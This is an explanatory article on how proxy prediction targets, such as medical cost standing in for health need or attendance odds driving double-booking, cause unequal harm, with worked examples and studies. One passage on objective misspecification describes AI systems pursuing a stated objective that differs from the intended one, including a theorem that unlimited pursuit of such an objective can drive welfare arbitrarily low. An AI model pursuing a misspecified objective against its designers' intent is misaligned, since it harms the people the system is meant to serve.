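# How proxy targets in low-stakes prediction tasks produce serious harm

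## What a prediction target is and how it can differ from the goal

A proxy target is a recorded quantity that an organisation trains a model to predict because what it wants to know is hard to measure. Hospitals, insurers, tax agencies and advertising platforms run many such models, mostly for routine decisions such as which patients get extra care, which tax returns go to an auditor, and which users see a job advertisement. The predictions are often accurate, but they can still cause harm if the proxy differs from what it stands for, especially when the gap is larger for some groups of people than for others.

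### From goal to decision

Suppose a college can pay for personal tutors for 3 percent of its students and wants the tutors to go to those who most need help. Need for help is the goal, but no database has a column for it. The college does log visits to its drop-in study centre, so its analysts choose next term's visits as the target, the quantity the model learns to predict (also called the label in machine learning). They take past students' records, such as grades and course load, and fit a formula that links them to the number of visits that followed. They then use the formula to predict each current student's visits. Finally, the college applies a decision rule, ranking students by predicted visits and offering tutors to the top 3 percent.

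Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) put these steps into notation in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. X stands for what an institution knows about a person and Y for the outcome. The score R(X) = E[Y | X] is the average outcome among people with those characteristics. A very common decision rule is to act if R(X) is greater than a threshold t, which the budget often fixes. The paper adds that, in practice, staff usually mix the score with their own judgment.

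The college's analysts did nothing unusual. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of lenders who want to know about creditworthiness and instead predict the chance of a missed loan payment. Liu and colleagues point out that institutions collect most of their data to run their own affairs. In health care, that often means billing. An analyst who predicts a billing figure may know that it is a stand-in but have no better measure available.

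### The gap between target and goal

Y* denotes the goal and Y the target. The gap for a given person is Y − Y*. Both must be in the same unit, so Y* here is the number of visits a student would make if need alone determined it. A student who needs ten visits and makes ten has a gap of zero. One who needs ten but makes six, because they work in the evenings, when the centre is open, has a gap of −4.

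A perfect model predicts six visits for the second student, and six is the right answer to the question the analysts asked. It is four short as an estimate of need. The total error splits into two parts:

R − Y* = (R − Y) + (Y − Y*)

Training reduces the first part, the difference between the prediction and the target, and more data or a better algorithm will reduce it further. Neither will change the second part, the difference between the target and the goal, which the analysts set when they chose the target.

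Whether the gap does damage depends on how it varies between students. If the centre closes for two weeks and every student makes two fewer visits than they need, the counts understate everyone's need, but the order of the students stays the same, and so does the top 3 percent. A fixed threshold, such as "ten visits or more", would wrongly exclude some students. If only commuting students lose two visits, the order changes. A commuter who needs ten visits ranks level with a resident who needs eight, and every commuter near the cut-off could lose a tutor to someone with less need.

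Gaps between the prediction target and the goal can also be random, leaving no group worse off than another. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) reports that researchers have often assumed errors in a predicted variable are of this seemingly harmless kind, which may explain why they have received less attention than errors in a model's inputs. The assumption often fails, and the article gives the example of arrests, which differ from actual offending in ways that are not random.

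### Two worked examples

Both kinds of gap are easy to quantify with standard normal scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of need. The target equals need in the larger group but is 0.3 standard deviations below need for everyone in the smaller group. A cut-off that selects the top 3 percent of the larger group is 1.88 standard deviations above average need. Members of the smaller group reach it only if their need is at least 2.18 standard deviations above average, and about 1.5 percent of them do.

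| Cut-off | Larger group selected | Smaller group selected | Smaller group's rate as a share of the larger group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Top 10 percent | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| Top 3 percent | 3% | 1.5% | 0.49 |

The gap is the same in every row, but its relative effect grows as the cutoff rises. The normal curve thins out quickly towards the end, so a small shift there removes a large share of the people above the cutoff. The smaller group loses about a quarter of its places when the cutoff is the median, and about half when only the top 3 percent are selected. A scheme that selects a small share of people is therefore more exposed to a group difference in its target than one that serves half the population.

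In the second example, the groups do not differ, but the target tracks the goal imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.7. The people in the top 3 percent on any standard normal score average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean (the height of the normal curve at the cut-off, 0.068, divided by 0.03). With a perfect target, that is also their average on the goal. If target and goal follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.7 lowers their average on the goal to 0.7 × 2.3, or about 1.6, and only about a third of the people selected belong to the top 3 percent on the goal. The rest of the neediest students get no help, and the college spends much of its money on students whose need is real but less pressing. Comparing groups would not reveal this loss, because it falls evenly across them.

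### Calibration and label choice bias

The standard check on a score is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual values. Among students with a predicted eight visits, the actual average should be about eight. Analysts can run the check for everyone together or within each group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, give the version for two groups: at any score R, the average outcome should be the same in both. For the college's students that is

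E[Y | R, commuter] = E[Y | R, resident]

There are other tests of bias, such as equal selection rates, but a system generally cannot pass all of them at once. Calibration is suitable when a score is used to decide who gets something scarce, because it tests whether people with equal scores are alike in what matters for that decision.

But the formula doesn't specify which outcome to use. Since Y* equals Y minus the gap, a group's average need at a given score equals its average target at that score minus its average gap. If the score passes the check on Y, the average target is the same for both groups, so their average needs differ by exactly as much as their average gaps. Commuters have a gap of −2 and residents a gap of 0, so at every score commuters need two more visits' worth of help than residents with the same score. In this situation, a score that passes the check on the target must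 fail it on the goal. Mullainathan (2021) summarized the point as an equation in slides about a care-management algorithm that predicted patients' costs: "accurate utilization prediction = biased health prediction".

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term label choice bias for unequal treatment of groups that arises because developers chose the target badly, even if the model predicts it well. It contrasts this with the more familiar failure in which a system has the right target but is less accurate for some people. Its example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Pulse oximeters measure the right thing but are less accurate for Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mostly on White patients. Checking accuracy by group reveals that fault but not label choice bias.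 Removing race or postcode from the inputs does not fix label choice bias either, since a model can reproduce a biased target from other variables.

Testing a model on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not show whether the prediction target matches the goal. Passi and Barocas (2019) observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the test data normally get their labels from the same process as the training data. If arrests stand in for crime in both, a good test result confirms only that the model predicts arrests. Finding out whether it also predicts crime requires separate evidence about crime.

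Courts dealt with flawed proxies long before machine learning was common. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set minimum heights and weights for its guards. The job required strength, but the prison system used body size as a proxy instead of testing strength directly, and the rule excluded many women.

### Where the idea comes from

Management researchers know this problem from studying incentives. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 essay, Kerr (1995) observes that people and animals find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". An organisation that rewards A while hoping for B should therefore expect to get A.

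*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994), a reply to the essay, argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so an inconsistent reward may be deliberate and sensible. Likewise, a prediction target is wrong only relative to a goal, and an outsider can misjudge which goal an organisation has. For example, when an insurer predicts costs in order to set aside enough money for next year, its target matches its goal.

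An organisation that wants to help people still has to choose whom to reach. The college might want to reach the students in most difficulty or those a tutor would help most, and these may be different students. Liu and colleagues describe a US scheme that scored people claiming unemployment benefit by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. An evaluation found that the predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The target was reasonable if the goal was to reach people facing long unemployment, but close to useless for identifying who would gain most from the services.

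Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) applied Kerr's phrase to algorithms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, and argued that a mismeasured target can reproduce racial bias in a form that is harder to detect than others. Kerr's folly depends on employees responding to the reward, whereas a badly chosen prediction target can cause harm even if nobody adjusts their behaviour to meet it. The commuting students can lose their tutors without knowing about the model.

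Passi and Barocas studied problem formulation, the stage of a project at which such targets are set. In their opening example, an employer wants to hire "good" sales staff but cannot measure how personable applicants are, so it predicts their sales figures instead. Their main evidence comes from six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large US e-commerce company. One subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads". The staff first defined a good lead as one that a given dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data to predict this. They turned to credit scores, which the company had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges that overlapped between suppliers. To make the sorting easier, business analysts proposed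 a single dividing line at 500, since market wisdom held that people above it were far more likely to get a loan, and a good lead came to mean a person with a score above 500.

Each substitution had a practical reason, usually to do with what the data could support. By the end, a business analyst attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned what made a lead good. The model did little better than a coin flip and the company halted the project, so the case documents how the target drifted but not any resulting harm.

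In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. The interviews suggest that the habit is not limited to one company. One data scientist had set out to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available measurements. Several would drop a project if its accuracy fell below a fixed minimum, but were flexible about whether the target captured the intended concept, which no single number measures. Another, however, abandoned a model for coeliac disease after noticing that its training data covered only patients who already looked ill to their doctors. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common either practice is.

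This fault is a case of what AI researchers call objective misspecification, in which a system pursues a stated objective that differs from the intended one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares it to a flawed contract between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who carries it out. Some contracts are flawed because they were badly drafted, but it is often impossible to write one that covers every eventuality, so some mismatch is normal. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models, whose designers would have to specify the right reward for every possible input and output to avoid a mismatch.

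*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with limited resources in which people value several things and the system's objective includes only some of them. It gives the conditions under which pursuing such an objective without limit drives overall welfare arbitrarily low. This result concerns an agent that keeps reshaping its surroundings. The college's model only produces a list, and the damage it can do depends on the decision rule and on how many people the rule covers. The calculation for the top 3 percent is therefore a better guide than the theorem to the harm such systems can do.

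### What "low-stakes" means, and three grades of evidence

A prediction task is low-stakes if the people who deploy or regulate it class it that way, whatever its effect on people. The college would class its tutoring list as routine administration, but a student who fails the year for lack of a tutor might not see it that way. The classification matters because some rules set the amount of scrutiny by how serious a system's intended use appears. It can also lead developers to accept lower standards during design. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who developed an online maths tutoring platform and accepted an imperfect proxy for students' test scores, partly because the application "isn't high stakes" compared with something like university admissions.

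The evidence that such systems have harmed people varies widely in strength. The strongest comes from records of a deployed system that show who received which score, what the organisation did about it and what happened afterwards. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had all of these records for a care-management algorithm. Few outsiders have them, since most large systems are proprietary. Even good records may be incomplete evidence of harm, because a measured difference in who gets help does not establish that anyone's health got worse.

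Researchers simulate harm by running a model or decision rule on data and computing what would follow. Liu and colleagues do this with a rule from Cook County, Illinois, that recommended supervised release for some defendants awaiting trial. Their calculation assumes that judges follow every recommendation, although judges there have wide discretion. A simulation like this can correctly identify how a harm arises and still produce a wrong estimate of its size.

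Alleged harm comes from a complaint or lawsuit and is one side's account until a court decides the facts. The allegations may turn out to be true, and a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to get a company's internal records. A single study can also contain more than one grade of evidence. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured the racial disparity in scores that a hospital was using, but they simulated how many more Black patients would receive help without that disparity.

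## Predicted medical cost and who receives extra care

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with several serious illnesses to try to keep them out of hospital. Places are scarce, and programmes usually fill them by ranking patients on how much their care is likely to cost. The best evidence of how this affects patients comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who in 2019 traced a widely sold cost-prediction algorithm from its inputs to the people a large academic hospital enrolled.

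### What the programmes offer

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began a programme of this kind in 2006 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. *Managing high-risk patients* (Kodner, 2015) describes how it worked. Twelve nurse case managers worked in primary care doctors' offices, each looking after about 200 patients. The nurse assessed each new patient, drew up a care plan with the doctor, and then kept in touch by phone, at appointments and sometimes at home. Much of the work was practical, such as explaining medicines, arranging transport and rebooking missed appointments. The nurse got an email and a pager alert whenever a patient came to the emergency department. A pharmacist reviewed the prescriptions of patients on many drugs, and a mental health team dealt with psychiatric problems and addiction.

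The hospital picked these 2,619 patients from 15,230 people on Medicare, using their past costs and a risk score that the government had commissioned to set payments to private insurers. Their care had cost an average of $22,500 in the previous year. Doctors who read the list agreed that it contained their sickest patients. Their agreement supports the choice of people on the list, but it is little evidence of whether the list missed equally ill people because their costs were low.

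### Why hospitals rank patients by cost

Ideally, a hospital would know which patients would benefit most from a nurse's attention, but this is a causal question and hard to answer. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so developers only have to predict need. They then use cost as a proxy for need. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

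Hospitals also have a financial reason to care about cost, because under newer contracts with insurers they share the risk that their patients' care will be expensive. Predicting cost was standard across the industry by 2019. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

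The algorithm in the 2019 study uses a year of insurance claims to predict its target, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and itemised costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received further information about them and decided whether they would benefit. Scores below the 55th percentile prompted no review.

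### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, mostly through commercial plans, and their average age was 51. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and target as well as its output, so they could check its calibration against both the patients' later costs and their health.

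The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. But the score reflected health poorly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent.

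A count of diagnoses depends partly on who sees a doctor, so the laboratory results and blood pressure readings are important supporting evidence. At any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Projections from earlier clinical research, rather than a count of deaths at this hospital, suggest that gaps of that size would change the death rate by 7.6 percent for blood pressure and 30 percent for diabetes.

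The score fails as a measure of health because equally ill patients can have different medical costs. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

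Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone was insured. The researchers cite earlier work on other obstacles. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients trust the health system less. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. It is unclear from the hospital's data how much each obstacle contributes.

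Comparing scores by race alone would not have shown that the system ranked Black patients too low. Black patients in the sample had slightly higher average scores than White patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile, so the system could appear to favour them. But their scores should have been higher still, because they had 58 percent more active chronic conditions on average and only 12 percent higher costs.

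The researchers simulated a ranking without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of patients above it who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This is the study's most quoted result, and it is easy to read too much into it. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the simulation covers only automatic identification for the programme. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified, while only 1.3 percent of the sample took part. The swaps also used each patient's actual illness during the year, which a hospital cannot know when it draws up its list, so an algorithm that has to predict illness would close less of the difference.

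### The same data with three different targets

To compare targets, the researchers trained three algorithms of their own on two-thirds of the data. They left out race and used the same training method for all three, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the results for the top 3 percent of patients by each score in the remaining third of the data.

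| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. For each outcome, the share found in the top group differs by 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points between the best and worst algorithms. The Black share of the group differs by 12.6 points, nearly doubling from the lowest to the highest, because a high cutoff magnifies small changes in the ranking.

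Obermeyer and colleagues call the algorithms' predictive performance "notably similar". That is fair for avoidable costs, where predicting illness instead of total cost loses only half a point. It is a little generous for total costs, where the top group's share falls by about a quarter, though its share of chronic illness rises by about two-fifths. The main loss for a hospital that changes its target is in its ability to find patients who will be expensive for any reason.

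The researchers use the racial make-up of the top group as a test for label choice bias. If R and R′ are scores trained on two different targets, and t is a cutoff that selects a group of similar size under each, the test asks whether

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

Predicted cost and chronic conditions identify very different groups of patients, so the choice of target strongly affects the racial makeup of those who receive extra care. The argument for using chronic conditions is that the programme exists to manage them.

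### Why the doctors' review changed so little

A primary care doctor who knows a patient might be able to correct a misleading score. To measure the doctors' effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated choosing patients at random from those with similar scores, keeping the enrolment rate at each score unchanged. The simulated group was 18.3 percent Black, compared with 19.2 percent of the patients who actually enrolled. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

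The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But the doctors may have corrected none of it, since the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.83). The review also did not select sicker people in general. Those who enrolled had 3.3 percent of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent under the lottery and 6.4 percent under the ranking by illness.

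The hospital's review process probably explains much of this. Doctors received prompts only about patients who already had fairly high scores, and they couldn't tell from a prompt about one patient that another who was just as ill had a lower score. Enrolment also depended on factors outside the doctor's control, such as which practice the patient attended and whether they had continuous insurance. Some decisions may have been better than they look, because a doctor might reasonably pass over a very sick patient whom the programme could not help.

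### The manufacturer and the regulators

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. Its staff repeated the work on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

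The replication is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The 84 percent figure calls for more caution because the new target includes a measure of health and was also judged by a measure of health, so some improvement was to be expected. The figure also describes scores calculated on existing data and does not measure any change in who received care. In 2019, using a better target in the product was still a plan.

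The paper did not name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a division of the insurance and health-services company UnitedHealth Group. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. It said the cost model was one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth Group offered a similar defence in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), saying that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do" and that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

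Nobody disputes that the model predicts cost well, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, its stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could direct help to patients who had them. The appeal to doctors is also weak, given the enrolment figures. Optum has a point about its customers, since the hospital chose the two cutoffs and decided what would follow from them. A vendor can sell an accurate cost prediction, and a hospital can use it as a measure of need, without either checking that it measures need.

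New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The departments called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them, though this was their view of the law and not a court's finding. The letter is quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

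The following year, Congress asked a federal research agency to review "race- and ethnicity-based algorithms" in health care, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. The phrase suits formulas that adjust a result for the patient's race, such as an older equation for kidney function, but it doesn't fit well with an algorithm that never used race and went wrong because of what it was built to predict.

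### Testing the case for cost

A reasonable argument for predicting cost is that care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker patients cost more on average. A hospital could sensibly send a nurse to the patients whose care is about to become most expensive. If saving money were the only goal, the racial difference in illness would be regrettable but would not make cost the wrong target.

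Even if the only aim is to save money, total cost is a poor choice of target. It includes both planned operations and preventable emergencies, and a case manager can hope to prevent only the emergencies. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Hospitals with that aim should therefore predict avoidable cost. In the three-target experiment, the algorithm that predicted avoidable cost found more of those costs than the total-cost algorithm did (21.5 against 18.7 percent), and the Black share of its top group was also higher (21.0 against 14.1 percent).

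It is uncertain how much the programmes save. An independent evaluation of the Massachusetts General programme found fewer hospital admissions and substantial savings for Medicare, but it compared the patients with similar people at other Boston hospitals rather than assigning patients at random. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports a randomised trial of a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, with 800 patients who had been in hospital repeatedly. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3 percent of those in the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of those receiving usual care.

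The Camden trial also shows how a programme can appear to work when it does not. Among patients in the programme, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. People who have just had an unusually bad spell tend to improve afterwards, with or without a case manager, so admissions are likely to fall in a programme that selects them.

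Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) later reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more. Most of these researchers worked for the organisation that ran the programme. More important, patients who are willing and able to participate may differ from other patients in ways that also keep them out of hospital.

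The 2019 study showed that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score. How much this harmed them depends on how much the programme would have helped them, and the trial results conflict on that point.

### Need and likely benefit

Switching from cost to illness brings the target closer to need, but leaves untouched the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. Write Y(0) for the number of emergency visits and hospital stays a patient would have without the programme, and Y(1) for the number with it. For people with characteristics X, the expected benefit is

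B(X) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

A risk score estimates something close to E[Y(0) | X], only the first half of the expression. Ranking patients by risk puts them in the right order only if benefit rises with risk. The second half is harder to learn because no patient is seen both with and without the programme at the same time.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how the patients at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from extra care. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be very expensive, but a case manager can do almost nothing for them. Someone who has just started on insulin may have modest predicted costs, but a few phone calls at that point could prevent a crisis. Programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, still typically select the 3 to 5 percent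 of members with the highest predicted cost or hospital use.

Sheth and colleagues tested an alternative in Washington State in 2024. They studied 9,266 Medicaid patients in the top 30 percent for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of risk, while the other switched to contacting them in order of predicted benefit. An algorithm had learned to predict benefit by comparing outcomes for earlier patients who took part in the programme with outcomes for those who did not. Staff received a ranked list each month without knowing how it had been made. After the switch, patients at the second group of clinics had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the first group's results, or roughly one fewer per person per year.

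That is a remarkably large effect for changing the order of a contact list, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The clinics and the company running the programme chose which sites would switch, and most of the researchers worked for the company. The figures also don't quite match. Staff reached about 31 percent of the patients, and the difference among those patients was 208.4 visits per 1,000 patient-months. If they accounted for all of the improvement, the average across everyone would have been about 64, not 92.4. The margins of error are wide enough that the mismatch could be chance, but the clinics may also have differed in some other way.

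The benefit score also uses a proxy target, because it counts only reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays as benefit. That suits the company, which earns its income from reducing them. If a patient's pain or depression improved without any change in hospital use, the score would record no benefit. Both groups of clinics worked from the top 30 percent of patients by predicted use, so either system could leave out people who were ill but seldom went to hospital.

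### Later evidence on cost

Other researchers have returned to the 2019 data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released in a synthetic version to protect patients' privacy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* uses the same three targets to try out a method for auditing data sets. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines what a hospital can do if cost is the only target it has. The researchers trained two models to predict future cost, one on everything available, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on current health alone. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model trained on current health alone found more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size.

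Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a person gets care. If two people are equally ill and one has spent less, that person will probably keep spending less, and a model that includes past costs will rank them lower. Leaving out past costs makes the model better at identifying who needs extra care, even though it predicts spending less accurately.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of a measure's validity, and that the real objection to using it is ethical. Cost would have passed tests run on all patients together. But in 2019 an ordinary comparison of the average illness of Black and White patients with the same score exposed the problem. The usual methods were adequate once someone applied them to health instead of cost.

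Scores that predict spending can disadvantage patients because of where they live as well as their race. Medicare's own risk score, which Massachusetts General used to choose its patients, also predicts spending. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the score in 4.2 million people, of whom 875,000 lived in rural areas. Nearly nine in ten of the rural group were White. The score predicted more spending than rural patients actually had, by 2 percent for most of them and by 10 percent for those poor enough to have Medicaid as well. When the researchers used the same information to predict deaths, the rural death rate was 17 percent higher than predicted, and the urban rate was 4 percent lower. Death is a crude measure of need and may partly reflect worse care, but it gets recorded whether or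 not a person can reach a doctor.

### Cost in payments to insurers

Medicare's score was designed for paying private insurers, a purpose for which cost is a more natural target. The government pays these insurers a fixed sum per member, and if the sum were the same for everyone, they would profit most by attracting healthy people. Risk adjustment reduces this incentive by paying more for members who are likely to cost more. The formula predicts spending from age, sex, diagnoses and a few other characteristics.

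Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, approximated the formula with data on 4.4 million people. On average, it predicted $691 a year more per Black member than Medicare spent, $1,088 more per Hispanic member and $129 less per White member. At the hospital, by contrast, predicted and actual costs matched for both races. A likely explanation is that the Medicare formula does not use past spending. A Black and a White member of the same age and sex with the same diagnoses get much the same prediction, even if one has always received less care.

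The formula overpredicts spending for Black and Hispanic members, which is an error by the usual standard of calibration. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues, 2023) argues that this error is useful. It holds that risk adjustment should serve the social goals of the payment system, and that accurate prediction matters only so far as it helps with that. If a group gets too little care, basing payments on an accurate forecast of its spending would perpetuate the shortfall. Paying more than the group's care now costs gives insurers the money to provide more.

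The argument casts doubt on the popular reform of adding social factors such as poverty or housing to the formula. McWilliams and colleagues warn that this may achieve little or even backfire. If poorer members use less care than others with the same diagnoses, a formula that includes poverty will set lower payments for them. Massachusetts has nevertheless used social factors in its Medicaid payments since 2016, according to *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* (2023). The two positions are compatible because the effect depends on the spending records. Including a social problem raises payments if it has led to higher spending, but lowers them if it has mainly kept people away from doctors.

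Reitsma and colleagues took a more direct approach. They estimated what members of minority groups would cost if they used care as White members do, then required the formula's payments to match those estimates. This added another $518 a year for each Black member. Departing from the recorded target in this way reduced the share of spending differences the formula explained by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The extra money would go to the insurer, however, and the researchers note that Medicare would need a separate way to ensure it reached the patients.

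## Predicted missed appointments and who is double-booked

Clinics lose time and money when patients miss appointments. *Predicting no-show appointments in a pediatric hospital in Chile using machine learning* cites a review of 105 studies that put the average no-show rate at 23 percent worldwide. Many clinics compensate by booking two patients into one slot, and some use a model to choose which patients to double-book. The model predicts whether a patient will attend, which is close to what a clinic needs to know to plan its schedule. Much of the harm comes from how clinics use this fairly reasonable prediction, whereas in the care-management programmes it began with the choice of target.

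### How predictive overbooking works

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe a system with two parts. A machine-learning model uses past appointment records to estimate each patient's chance of attending. Its inputs can include earlier absences, the day of the week, and socio-economic details such as postcode, marital status and employment. A scheduling program then takes the estimates and looks for the timetable with the lowest cost, where

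cost = a × patients' waiting + b × doctor's idle time + c × doctor's overtime

The weights a, b and c express how much the clinic minds each kind of lost time. The timetable with the least weighted lost time puts the patients least likely to attend into a shared slot or the slot right after it. If both patients in a shared slot turn up, one has to wait, and the delay carries over into the next appointment. The program keeps that risk low by pairing patients who are unlikely to both come.

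Suppose two patients share a 30-minute slot and each has a 50 percent chance of attending. If one attends, the other has a 50 percent chance of coming too, in which case each has a 50 percent chance of being seen second and waiting 30 minutes. The average wait for a patient who attends is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 minutes. A patient booked alone in the first slot of the day does not wait.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with five patients and four slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Three patients are Black and have a low predicted chance of attending, and the other two have a high one. The table adds numbers to their example, on the assumption that the chances are 50 and 90 percent, everyone who comes is on time, and each appointment takes exactly 30 minutes.

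| Slot | Patient | Chance of attending | Average wait for a patient who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Non-Black | 90% | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 (shared) | Black | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 9:30 (shared) | Black | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:00 | Black | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | Non-Black | 90% | 3.8 minutes |

The program selects this timetable because it is more efficient overall. If the two patients with a 90 percent chance of attending shared the 9:30 slot instead, total waiting would rise from about 15 minutes per session to about 43, and the doctor's idle time and overtime would each rise by nearly three minutes. But the selected timetable makes Black patients wait four times as long, on average, as the other two patients.

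When a clinic double-books patients who are predicted to miss appointments, the extra waiting falls entirely on those who turn up. They were double-booked partly because other people with similar records missed appointments, so the waiting is hard to defend as a fair consequence of absences.

### The study of a specialty clinic

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. The data set covered about 40,000 appointments, and the clinic is on the East Coast of the United States, according to Jercich's news report *Study*. About 60 percent of the clinic's patients were White and 30 percent were Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm* (2023).

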